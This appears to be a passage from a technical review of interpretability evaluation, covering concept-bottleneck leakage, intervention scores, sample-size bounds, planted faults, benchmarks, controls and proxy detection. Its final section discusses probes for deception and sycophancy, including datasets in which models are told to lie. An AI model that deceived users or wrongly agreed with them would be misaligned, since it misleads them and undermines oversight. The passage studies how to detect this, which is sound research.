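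That figure is almost exactly what a pure torus detector would score. If a picture is equally likely to contain two, three or four different shapes, the torus and the icosphere are both present or both absent in

⅓ × (7/15 + 8/20 + 7/15) ≈ 44%

of pictures. The encoder had evidently learned the easier shape and reported it under both names. Training a separate model for each concept, and giving more weight to pictures with only one of the two shapes, produced promising early results. That remedy needs such pictures to exist, and at a correlation of 1 there are none.

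### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues measure the response to corrections with

S = A_ref − A_corr

where A_corr is the model's accuracy after someone has corrected every slot, and A_ref is the accuracy of a predictor of the same type trained separately on the true concepts. Comparing with A_ref allows for tasks that this type of predictor could never fully solve. A score of 0 is ideal.

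Models with similar accuracy can have very different intervention scores. On a small artificial dataset, two models had concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and task accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%, but their intervention scores were 0.000 and 0.301. Given only true concept values, the second model fell 30 percentage points short of the reference. On another dataset, two models with perfect concept accuracy scored 0.000 and 0.674.

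According to Parisini and colleagues, poor performance after corrections proves that a model has leakage, but a model with leakage can still perform well. If true concept values make a model worse, f must have been relying on something those values lack. The evidence that leaking models can perform well comes partly from concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", instead of a single number. A correction chooses between the vectors, but the encoder computes both from the picture, so either can carry information about the species. Such models can leak more and still respond better to corrections. On CUB, their accuracy stayed about the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts from training, which suggests that much of the information they used came from outside the named concepts.

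Poor performance after corrections is stronger evidence of leakage when accuracy falls below its starting level than when the score is merely positive. Suppose the answer depends only on concept 1, but the encoder's input contains no information about concept 1, so the encoder fills that slot with noise. Concept 2 agrees with concept 1 in 80% of cases, and the encoder predicts it perfectly. Under sequential training, f learns to use the second slot and is right 80% of the time. Correcting both slots leaves its accuracy at 80%, while the reference predictor reaches 100%, so S = 0.20 even though neither slot has leaked anything.

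Like all corrections, the score also doesn't show what the slots respond to. It is 0 by construction for a successfully trained independent model with rounded slots, even if the "leg color" slot ignores the leg.

Computing CTL requires no corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that it correlated with the intervention score across eight datasets, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 (0.72 on CUB). They also found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task required.

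### Whether leakage has to go

The current dispute is about concept lists that are too short for the task. A model that uses only the listed concepts will make avoidable mistakes, and a more accurate model must get information from somewhere else.

Much research on leakage aims to suppress it. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a training penalty on the information that slots carry about the picture. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of a joint model with soft slots from 70.8% to 72.7%, compared with 91.9% for an unrestricted network. They also report less leakage and better responses to corrections.

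Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, and some leakage can be harmless if it stays where corrections don't disturb it. A hybrid model makes this possible by adding unlabelled neurons beside the named slots. A correction overwrites the slot and leaves those neurons, the residual R, as they were. Leakage is then benign under two conditions:

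sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information in the picture X that is relevant to the answer Y and missing from the concepts C. Localisation means that C̄ᵢ, the part of the model that a correction overwrites, carries as much information about Y as the true concept does. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, L_int, which is the error f makes when all the named slots hold their true values.

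The main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled neurons, trained with L_int, classified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independent model with almost no room for leakage. The two models' concept slots were about equally good at separating pictures with and without their concepts (AUROC was 93.7% for the hybrid model and 93.9% for the independent one). Correcting the hybrid model's slots raised its accuracy further.

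Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two predictors weighted their inputs. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs they weighted most heavily for each species. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. This is good evidence that f used the named slots much as the independent model did, even though it could also use 500 other neurons.

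Another experiment shows that a successful correction may reveal little about the encoder. Espinosa Zarlenga took a network without the usual concept training, picked 22 neurons, assigned each a concept and trained with L_int, which directly rewards good responses to corrections. Correcting these neurons then improved the network's answers. The neurons also came to follow their assigned concepts to some extent, with an average AUROC of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. But a good response to corrections after such training shows only that the training worked, so a separate test is needed to establish what the neurons detect.

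### When one correction makes things worse

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not make corrections safe. Their proof uses a model with one named concept c and one relevant factor u that is missing from the list. Each is 0 or 1, and the right answer is

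y = c + bu

where b is a number greater than 1. The encoder gets c wrong with a small probability p. The residual z doesn't store u itself. It stores whether u differs from the slot's value, 1 if so and 0 if not. The predictor recovers u by comparing z with the slot:

f(ĉ, z) = ĉ + b(ĉ ⊕ z)

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Let b = 10, let c and u both be 1, and suppose the encoder wrongly sets the slot to 0.

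| | Slot | Residual | Prediction | Right answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixed the slot but left the residual describing the old value, so f decoded the missing factor wrongly. With p = 1%, correcting the slot on every input raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this model, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits, a gap that approaches zero as p approaches zero. Correcting the slot can do any amount of harm, because b can be any size.

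The harm in the theorem is unlimited only because squared error has no upper limit. In this model, corrections make wrong answers worse but never make right answers wrong, so the share of wrong answers stays at p. Training with L_int would also penalise this predictor heavily, because with a single concept, correcting one slot means correcting them all. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the slots alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, since the response also depends on f, and the proof shows how large the error can become when one ignores f.

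The experiments are a more direct challenge to training with L_int. A user who checks a bird model will correct a few slots, not all of them, and L_int rewards good answers only when every slot is correct. Changing the wings to black while another colour slot still contains an error may create a combination that f never met in training. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term,

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

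which is positive whenever an additional correction increases the error. During training they sample different sets of corrected slots, from none to all but one.

They first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 missing ones, and tested every order of correcting the named concepts. Without either term, 84% of the orders were harmful, meaning that at some point the average error was higher than with no correction. Adding L_int removed the harm from correcting all five concepts, but not the harm from correcting only some of them. Using both terms reduced the worst harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. Full correction did more harm when the missing concepts mattered more to the answer.

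The bird experiment used 80 different lists of 50 concepts from CUB's full set of 312, with three hybrid models trained on each list and every model tested on the same 512 random orders of correction. Harm here is the rise in average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 slots raised the loss by 0.0198. With L_int alone, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding L_mono reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78% in all three cases.

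These harms are small. A rise of 0.0054 in log loss lowers the typical probability of the right species by about half a percent. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if the loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2% includes many orders whose harm no user would notice. But each figure is an average over 2,374 test photographs, which can hide much larger harm to the prediction for a single photograph.

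L_mono adjusts the predictor and the unlabelled neurons, but Verghese and colleagues block it from changing the named slots directly. The slots were slightly less accurate with both terms than with neither, with a mean squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.141. A "bill" slot that responds to the bird's body could keep responding to it even as corrections to the slot became safer. Testing whether the slot responds to the bill or the body still requires an edited photograph, like the one without a bill.

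## Controls, sample sizes and tests with known answers

If a researcher erases the bill from 20 photographs of birds and the "bill" slot drops below its cut-off in 18 of them, the pass rate is 90%. With only 20 photographs, though, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. More photographs would make the estimate more precise, but they would not show whether the test could have exposed a slot that responds to something other than the bill. To find that out, researchers need controls and networks whose inner workings are already known.

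### What a score averages over

Every score in an intervention test is an average over some collection of inputs and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input from a declared set, I is an intervention from another declared set, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. For interchange intervention accuracy, Y is 1 when the output matches the prediction and 0 when it doesn't. Changing either set changes what the score means.

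Asiaee's experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits show how much the swap rate can affect the result. A simplified version of the network kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test swapped some of these neurons' activations between two images, made the matching swap in the full network, and checked whether both networks gave the same answer. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report that gives a single figure for the simplified network's faithfulness therefore needs to include the swap rate.

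### How many tests

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score lies within

ε = √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one. This is the bound that Yan and colleagues used for neuron labels, with one claim in place of a list of candidates. Solving for n gives

n ≥ log(2/δ) / 2ε²

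For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is 3.689. A margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. A margin of 1 point requires 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 tests, because a margin one-fifth as wide requires 25 times as many tests.

The bound assumes nothing about the scores except that they lie between 0 and 1, so it is often wider than necessary. For the 20 bird photographs it gives a margin of 30 points, while an exact calculation for pass-or-fail results puts the true rate between about 68% and 99%. Whether the pairs are independent matters more than which formula is used. Making 738 pairs from ten photographs gives far less evidence than the formula assumes.

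The number of tests needed for each component grows slowly with the number of components tested. To be 95% sure that the margins hold for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at once, one can divide δ by 144. For a margin of 5 points, this raises the requirement from 738 to 1,732 tests per head.

### Checking before the end

Hoeffding's bound isn't valid if a researcher checks the results every 100 tests and stops when they look good. Each check is another chance to get a misleading score by luck, and stopping then makes that score the final result. A 95% interval based on the normal distribution misses the true value 5% of the time at any single check, but over ten equally spaced checks it misses at least once about 19% of the time.

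An anytime-valid confidence sequence repairs this. It supplies an interval for every n, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher may stop whenever they like. The simplest construction spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points by replacing δ in Hoeffding's bound with

δₙ = 6δ / π²n²

These amounts add up to δ, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. However, the resulting interval is wider. After 738 tests the margin is 10.9 points instead of 5, and reducing it to 5 takes 4,172 tests.

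A construction based on betting is much cheaper when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, one imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will differ from m:

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

The gambler sets each bet λ using only earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose every test succeeds and the researcher wants to rule out an m of 0.95. With λ at ½, the largest bet Asiaee allows, the capital grows by 2.5% per test and passes 20 after 122 tests. Asiaee's procedure starts with smaller bets and needed 125 tests, compared with 4,172 for the Hoeffding version.

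Asiaee applied both methods to circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that supposedly produces some behaviour. Each circuit here was a group of attention heads for the name task with Ann and Tom. Each test restored the heads' clean activations in a corrupted run and measured recovery, counting values below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to establish at least 90%, by betting | Tests to establish at least 95%, by betting |
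|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

With the Hoeffding version, the circuit with 13 heads needed 1,875 tests to establish 90%, and 2,000 tests were too few to establish 95% for any circuit. The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true score approaches the target, which is why the circuit with seven heads needed so many. Adding ten heads to the smallest circuit raised recovery by less than a point, so this score is weak evidence that all 13 matter.

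A researcher who sees failures will often want to test more cases like them. This is a good way to find errors, but it changes the average. Suppose conflict pairs make up 10% of the declared set and a researcher raises their share to half. A neuron that detects only grass, and so fails every conflict pair and passes every other pair, now scores 50% instead of 90%. To recover the original average, one weights each result by its intended share divided by its actual share, here 0.2 for conflict pairs and 1.8 for the rest:

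½ × 0.2 × 0% + ½ × 1.8 × 100% = 90%

That 90% is the correct score for the declared set, and 18,445 tests would estimate it to within one percentage point, but the neuron would still be detecting grass. Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate but cannot establish whether the metric captures the intended causal structure.

### Networks with a known algorithm

When researchers test a claim about an ordinary network, they usually have no independent way to check the result. One remedy is to build a network that implements a known algorithm. Tracr does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where the network stores each variable.

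Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, used Tracr to build transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence. They proposed an account of the computation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ, and they calculated that about 2.5ℓ tests would detect the error 95% of the time. Results from experiments with sequences of 2 to 15 tokens matched this calculation. The number of tests needed depended on how rarely the error appeared, not on the size of the transformer.

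More generally, if an account is wrong on a share p of the inputs, the chance that n random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at roughly n = 3/p. An error on 1% of inputs takes 299 tests. If only one natural pair in a thousand separates dogs from grass, it takes about 3,000 pairs to have a good chance of including even one, whereas a researcher who builds conflict pairs can start with them.

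Compiled weights are probably tidier than anything training produces, so other researchers train networks towards a known answer. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes digit-reading networks whose parts learned randomly assigned lookup tables, with 20 different assignments. Researchers can then compare an auditor's verdict on each part with the table that part learned. The paper also describes networks trained on images in which ink colour agreed with a property of the digits. These networks used the colour when the agreement was perfect, but mostly used the shape when it was 99%.

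In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to perform the name task through a circuit they had chosen. They then measured how well different methods ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, and random rankings averaged 0.44. Patching each connection individually scored lowest, at 0.28, even though most of the better methods are fast approximations of it.

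Exact patching had scored best at matching the whole model's behaviour on GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit for certain. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the known circuit because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection alone, so it can miss what several do together. The result concerns one artificial network, but it shows that a method can score best on the usual measure and still rank a known circuit badly.

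### Six planted faults

Méloux and colleagues also planted faults in accounts of small simulated systems. Each faulty account fitted ordinary observations as well as a true one. They compared more than thirty measures of an account's validity, including interchange intervention accuracy and a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE).

To compute CAE, one sets a variable in the account to a chosen value, sets the matching part of the system to the corresponding value, and measures how far the two results differ. The full version also assigns random values to the variables considered irrelevant in the account. If the results change, the account is missing variables that matter.

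| What the system does | What the false account claims | IIA | CAE, included variables only | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource affects the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A backup route sets y to 1 when a and b differ | y depends only on m | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
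| m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, separately | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| y is 1 when m is at least 2, and m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is 1 when m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2, whatever m is | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The third row shows why a swap can miss a mislabelled variable. When m from a run with x = 3 is put into a run with x = 1, the system's m is 6, so z = 9. The account's m is 9, so z = ⅔ × 9 + 3 = 9. The system and the account agree on every such swap because the account's second mistake cancels its first. Setting m to 6 in both exposes the mistake, since the system then gives 9 and the account gives 7.

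The results for IIA depend on how it is implemented. Activation patching normally uses activations from real inputs, and in the fifth system no input produces m = 1, the only value on which the two rules differ. Ordinary patching should therefore miss that fault. It should catch the sixth, because swapping m changes y in the system, while the account predicts no change. Either implementation catches two of the six faults. Whether a test needs to catch the fifth fault depends on the claim, since the false rule is correct in every ordinary run.

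Méloux and colleagues designed the faults to be invisible without intervention, which largely explains why purely observational measures did poorly. They also designed the measure that performed best. In their main benchmark of simulated systems, only a logic circuit and a gene network had any variables for the extra check to overwrite. The first two rows still support disturbing the components that supposedly don't matter in any patching study, which takes little extra work. The backup route in the second row resembles the backup heads in GPT-2.

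### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a named variable, as well as methods for finding circuits. Every method uses the same base and source inputs, and the final scores come from a private test set. For the name task, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

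The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in the residual stream. A training procedure chose which neurons and which sparse autoencoder features to swap.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
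| Position of the right option, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the right option, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| The carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search did best overall, as one would expect, since it was the only method that learned its directions from the hypothesis under test. The autoencoder features did no better than neurons. In Gemma-2-2B they sometimes scored a point higher at the best layer, but they usually scored lower. The autoencoders were general-purpose ones published by other researchers, so the result is evidence about using such features off the shelf.

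The last column is a baseline. Swapping the whole activation in at least one layer transferred the answer letter every time, so a score of 99% or 100% for a smaller component does not show that the method isolated the letter. The low scores for the carried 1 are harder to interpret, because the model may not compute a carry at all, or may store one in a form that none of these methods can find.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. In the contest to locate variables, one team submitted two extensions of DAS that added non-linear steps during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two raised the average for a city's continent from 75 to 84, for its country from 58 to 70 and for its language from 63 to 72. For the carried 1, the extension the team tried scored 53 and plain DAS scored 54.

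A private test set guards against memorised examples, but it does not show whether the new steps found a variable in the model or learned to compute it themselves. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more controls.

### Controls

The most direct control for a flexible search is to run it on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A powerful enough search can get a perfect score even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison between trained and untrained networks into a formal statistical test. For probes, the test eliminated some apparent discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

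Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels, which keeps the trained network but breaks the link between the inputs and the concept. This control shows how high a score the search can produce from a trained network's activations when the labels no longer match the concept. The control with an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the search.

Random components need to be matched to the ones being tested, as with the heads from the same layers in GPT-2. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group of features with a random group of the same size and distribution across layers, so that only the match to the concept differs. Random directions can also replace an autoencoder's learned ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) did this when measuring the traces that fine-tuning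 leaves in a model. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations with the learned directions and 16.4 with random ones. The trace was real, but detecting it did not depend on anything the autoencoder had learned.

Held-out templates test whether a result depends on wording. If every sentence in a search begins "When Ann and Tom", the final test should include sentences with a different structure as well as different names. A result must pass this test, but passing isn't enough to show that the part computes the intended concept, since even the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 still worked with new names.

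All of these are negative controls, in which the test should find nothing. A claim that a component does not carry a concept also needs a positive control, in which the test should find something. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a measurement that found no sign of a signal at one position in the prompt. The measurement could not detect the positive control there either, so the result was not evidence that the signal was absent. One arm of the fine-tuning study had a similar weakness. It could detect only changes above 0.081 in its overlap measure, but the known effect used as a positive control was 0.025 elsewhere in the study.

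### When analysts choose differently

Competent researchers can differ on which ablation to use, how to score the effect and where to set a cut-off. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits in GPT-2 small on the name task. The study combined options for seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominated and how many components it had.

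Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the cut-off. Mahale measured disagreement as the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that led to statement c. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers.

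Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size, since analysts will describe a circuit with 10,000 connections differently from one with ten. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell, but two analysts would still name different layers 27.1% of the time. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, so the search results were more consistent than chance.

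Using one agreed method to score circuits reduced the overall figure from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. The random seed, which selected the prompts, had almost no effect, so repeating an analysis with new seeds, a common check, would miss nearly all of this instability. The circuits also differed in behavior. Knowing which examples one circuit answered correctly barely helped predict which ones another would (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement).

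These figures come from one small model and one task. They also overrepresent one scoring rule, which accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits because it rejected almost none. Mahale wanted to judge whether such explanations could serve in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The proposed standard is to list the defensible analyses, run them all and report the share that support the most common statement. The loosest threshold considered was 80%, about twice the share found on this task.

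### What to report

A reader can judge an intervention test only if the report states:

- the component, how the researcher read it, the exact claim and the result that would have refuted it;
- the inputs and interventions behind the score, including the source of each replacement activation, the share of conflict pairs and any inputs left out;
- the score, with the score that chance would give and the score of a patch that does nothing;
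- the number of independent tests, the confidence interval, and whether anyone looked at the results before deciding to stop;
- how many components, directions and settings the researcher tried, and whether the final score comes from fresh data;
- the results of the same procedure on an untrained network, shuffled labels, matched random components and held-out templates, wherever these apply;
- a positive control and the smallest effect that the test could have detected;
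- the other defensible ways to run the analysis, and how many of them lead to the same conclusion.

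## Deciding between a detector and a proxy

Careful controls are of little use if several explanations predict the same test result. A neuron labelled "dog" may respond to dogs, to grass or to both, and each test described so far fails to distinguish between some of these explanations. Choosing a good combination of tests requires working out what each explanation predicts for each test.

### Six explanations and four tests

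Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Two questions are about dogs: "Is there a dog?" and its reverse, "Is the picture free of dogs?" An off-target question asks, "Is there a bicycle?" Let d, g and b equal 1 if the picture contains a dog, grass or a bicycle, and 0 if it doesn't. A component with activation a could be:

- a used detector, with a = d, on which the answers about dogs depend;
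- an unused detector, with a = d, which has no effect on the answers;
- a proxy detector, with a = g, which the network uses to answer questions about dogs;
- a mixed unit, with a = ½d + ½g, which the network uses in the same way;
- an answer unit, with a = 1 if the coming answer is yes and 0 if it is no, whatever the question;
- a general-purpose part, such as a large block of neurons, which carries d, g and b together and supplies them for every question.

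Crossed input edits add or remove the dog and the grass separately while the network is asked "Is there a dog?" Both detectors change only with the dog, the proxy detector changes only with the grass, and the mixed unit and the general-purpose part change with both. The answer unit also changes only with the dog, because a network that answers correctly says yes exactly when d is 1.

If the network uses the component, ablating it makes the answers about dogs worse. The answers about bicycles get worse only if they also depend on the component, as they do when it is the answer unit or the general-purpose part.

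In the conflict pairs, the base is an empty street and the source is either a dog on sand or an empty lawn. As before, a used detector changes the answer only for the dog, and a proxy detector changes it only for the lawn. A mixed unit activates at ½ on both sources, so it moves the score halfway each time. The answer unit and the general-purpose part behave like the used detector.

The lawn and the street already form a no-change pair for dogs, so to keep the two tests separate, the no-change pairs here match in g as well as d. In one pair, the source is the same empty street with the reversed question, whose answer is yes. Copying an answer unit therefore changes the base's answer, while copying any of the other components doesn't. In another pair, the base question is about bicycles, and the source is a street with a bicycle and the question "Is there a dog?" Only copying the general-purpose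 part transfers the information about the bicycle.

| Component | Crossed edits: activation changes with | Ablation: answers get worse about | Conflict pairs: answer changes for | No-change pairs: answer changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used detector | Dog | Dogs | Dog on sand | Nothing |
| Unused detector | Dog | Nothing | Neither source | Nothing |
| Proxy detector | Grass | Dogs | Empty lawn | Nothing |
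| Mixed unit | Dog and grass | Dogs | Both, halfway | Nothing |
| Answer unit | Dog | Dogs and bicycles | Dog on sand | Reversed question |
| General-purpose part | Dog and grass | Dogs and bicycles | Dog on sand | Bicycle |
| Still possible after the result a used detector predicts | Used, unused, answer | Used, proxy, mixed | Used, answer, general-purpose | Used, unused, proxy, mixed |

No single test separates all six, since each has at most four different outcomes. Only two of the six possible two-test combinations do: crossed edits with ablation, and conflict pairs with no-change pairs. Ablation with conflict pairs is enough to confirm a used detector but cannot distinguish an answer unit from a general-purpose part.

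The two patching tests are a better combination than crossed edits and ablation. Suppose a component carries a large signal for dogs, which the network ignores, and a small signal for grass, which it uses. Crossed edits mostly show a response to dogs, and ablation damages the answers about dogs, so the component looks like a detector that the network uses. Patching from an empty lawn shows that the network is using the grass signal instead. If patching changes nothing, the component could be an unused detector or could encode nothing, and crossed edits are needed to tell which.

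These predictions assume that the network has no backups for the component, and they depend on which inputs the test uses. An off-target question such as "What colour is the bicycle?" would not expose an answer unit, because its answer isn't yes or no. A network that relies on grass gets both conflict sources wrong, so researchers who follow the usual practice of discarding wrongly answered inputs will discard the pairs that would have revealed the proxy.

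Real results can be hard to match to any row. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", overlooking that the car has to be there. Linear probes distinguished prompts with such a hidden constraint from prompts without it, reaching 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied in the last token's activation from a prompt that stated the constraint outright.

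In GPT-OSS-20B, this changed the right answer's lead by less than 0.1 nats whether or not the constraint applied, as one would expect from an unused detector. In Qwen3-14B, it raised the lead by 6.38 nats where the constraint applied and lowered it by 0.84 nats where it didn't. Li and colleagues count this as a successful repair. But a used detector of the constraint should have produced the larger change where the constraint didn't apply, because only there do the source and base differ about the constraint. The patch may have carried something else, such as the emphasis that comes from stating the constraint.

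### A profession classifier that learned gender

Sometimes a concept and its proxy predict the training labels equally well. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation with short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

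They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Let p be its accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern, and q its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

profession accuracy = (p + q)/2

agreement with gender = (p + 1 − q)/2

because every wrong answer about a female professor or male nurse is the answer that gender predicts. The classifier had a profession accuracy of 61.9% and agreed with gender 87.4% of the time, which gives p = 99.3% and q = 24.5%. Changing the profession while holding gender fixed therefore changed the rate of "nurse" answers by p + q − 1, or about 24 percentage points. Changing the gender changed it by p − q, or about 75 points. The classifier was a mixed unit that relied mostly on the proxy.

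To remove the proxy, Marks and colleagues identified the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most affected the classifier. They read texts that activated each feature, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, and set those features to zero. Many of the 55 promoted words associated with women. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the original, confounded biographies.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | p | q | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
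|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The procedure, called SHIFT, used no labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. The information needed to distinguish gender from profession came from the texts used to interpret the features. Those texts were from a large general collection in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, so a reader can recognise a feature for "she" as a feature for gender.

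This is good evidence that the classifier stopped relying on gender, but the balanced set separates profession only from gender. The 12 remaining features might, for example, respond to hospitals and universities, which are also proxies for the two professions.

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task was too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Removing only the 10 features found right after the model's input layer raised accuracy to 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, then training an ordinary classifier on an earlier layer, gave 93.7%. However, someone has to suspect gender before deleting these words, whereas reading through the features could reveal a proxy nobody had thought of.

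*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned the case into a measure of how well an autoencoder separates concepts, known as spurious correlation removal. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such measures, defines the score as

S = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base)

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the features are removed, the original classifier, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The benchmark selects features automatically, using a probe trained on the proxy's labels, so it no longer tests whether anyone could discover an unknown proxy.

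The measure may not capture separation well either. In the 2024 study, scores rose on average as the autoencoders trained. But Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) found that scores fell during training for two of four autoencoders when the benchmark removed 10 features, a standard setting. On artificial data with known features, scores correlated negatively with the autoencoder's true quality when the benchmark removed many features. Chanin recommends against using the measure to evaluate autoencoders.

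### What a truth probe may track instead

A probe meant to detect truth or deception could instead detect one of many proxies, partly because researchers usually obtain lies by telling models to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply in the Liars' Bench dataset counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. A probe trained on such replies may detect the instruction rather than the lie.

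*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore applies its deception probe only to the model's reply. This keeps the probe from using the instruction's own activations, but attention heads can still copy information about the instruction into the reply's activations. The paper's sycophancy probe is restricted in a similar way. If it were also applied to the user's claim, it might learn to detect whether the claim was false instead of whether the model was wrongly agreeing with it.

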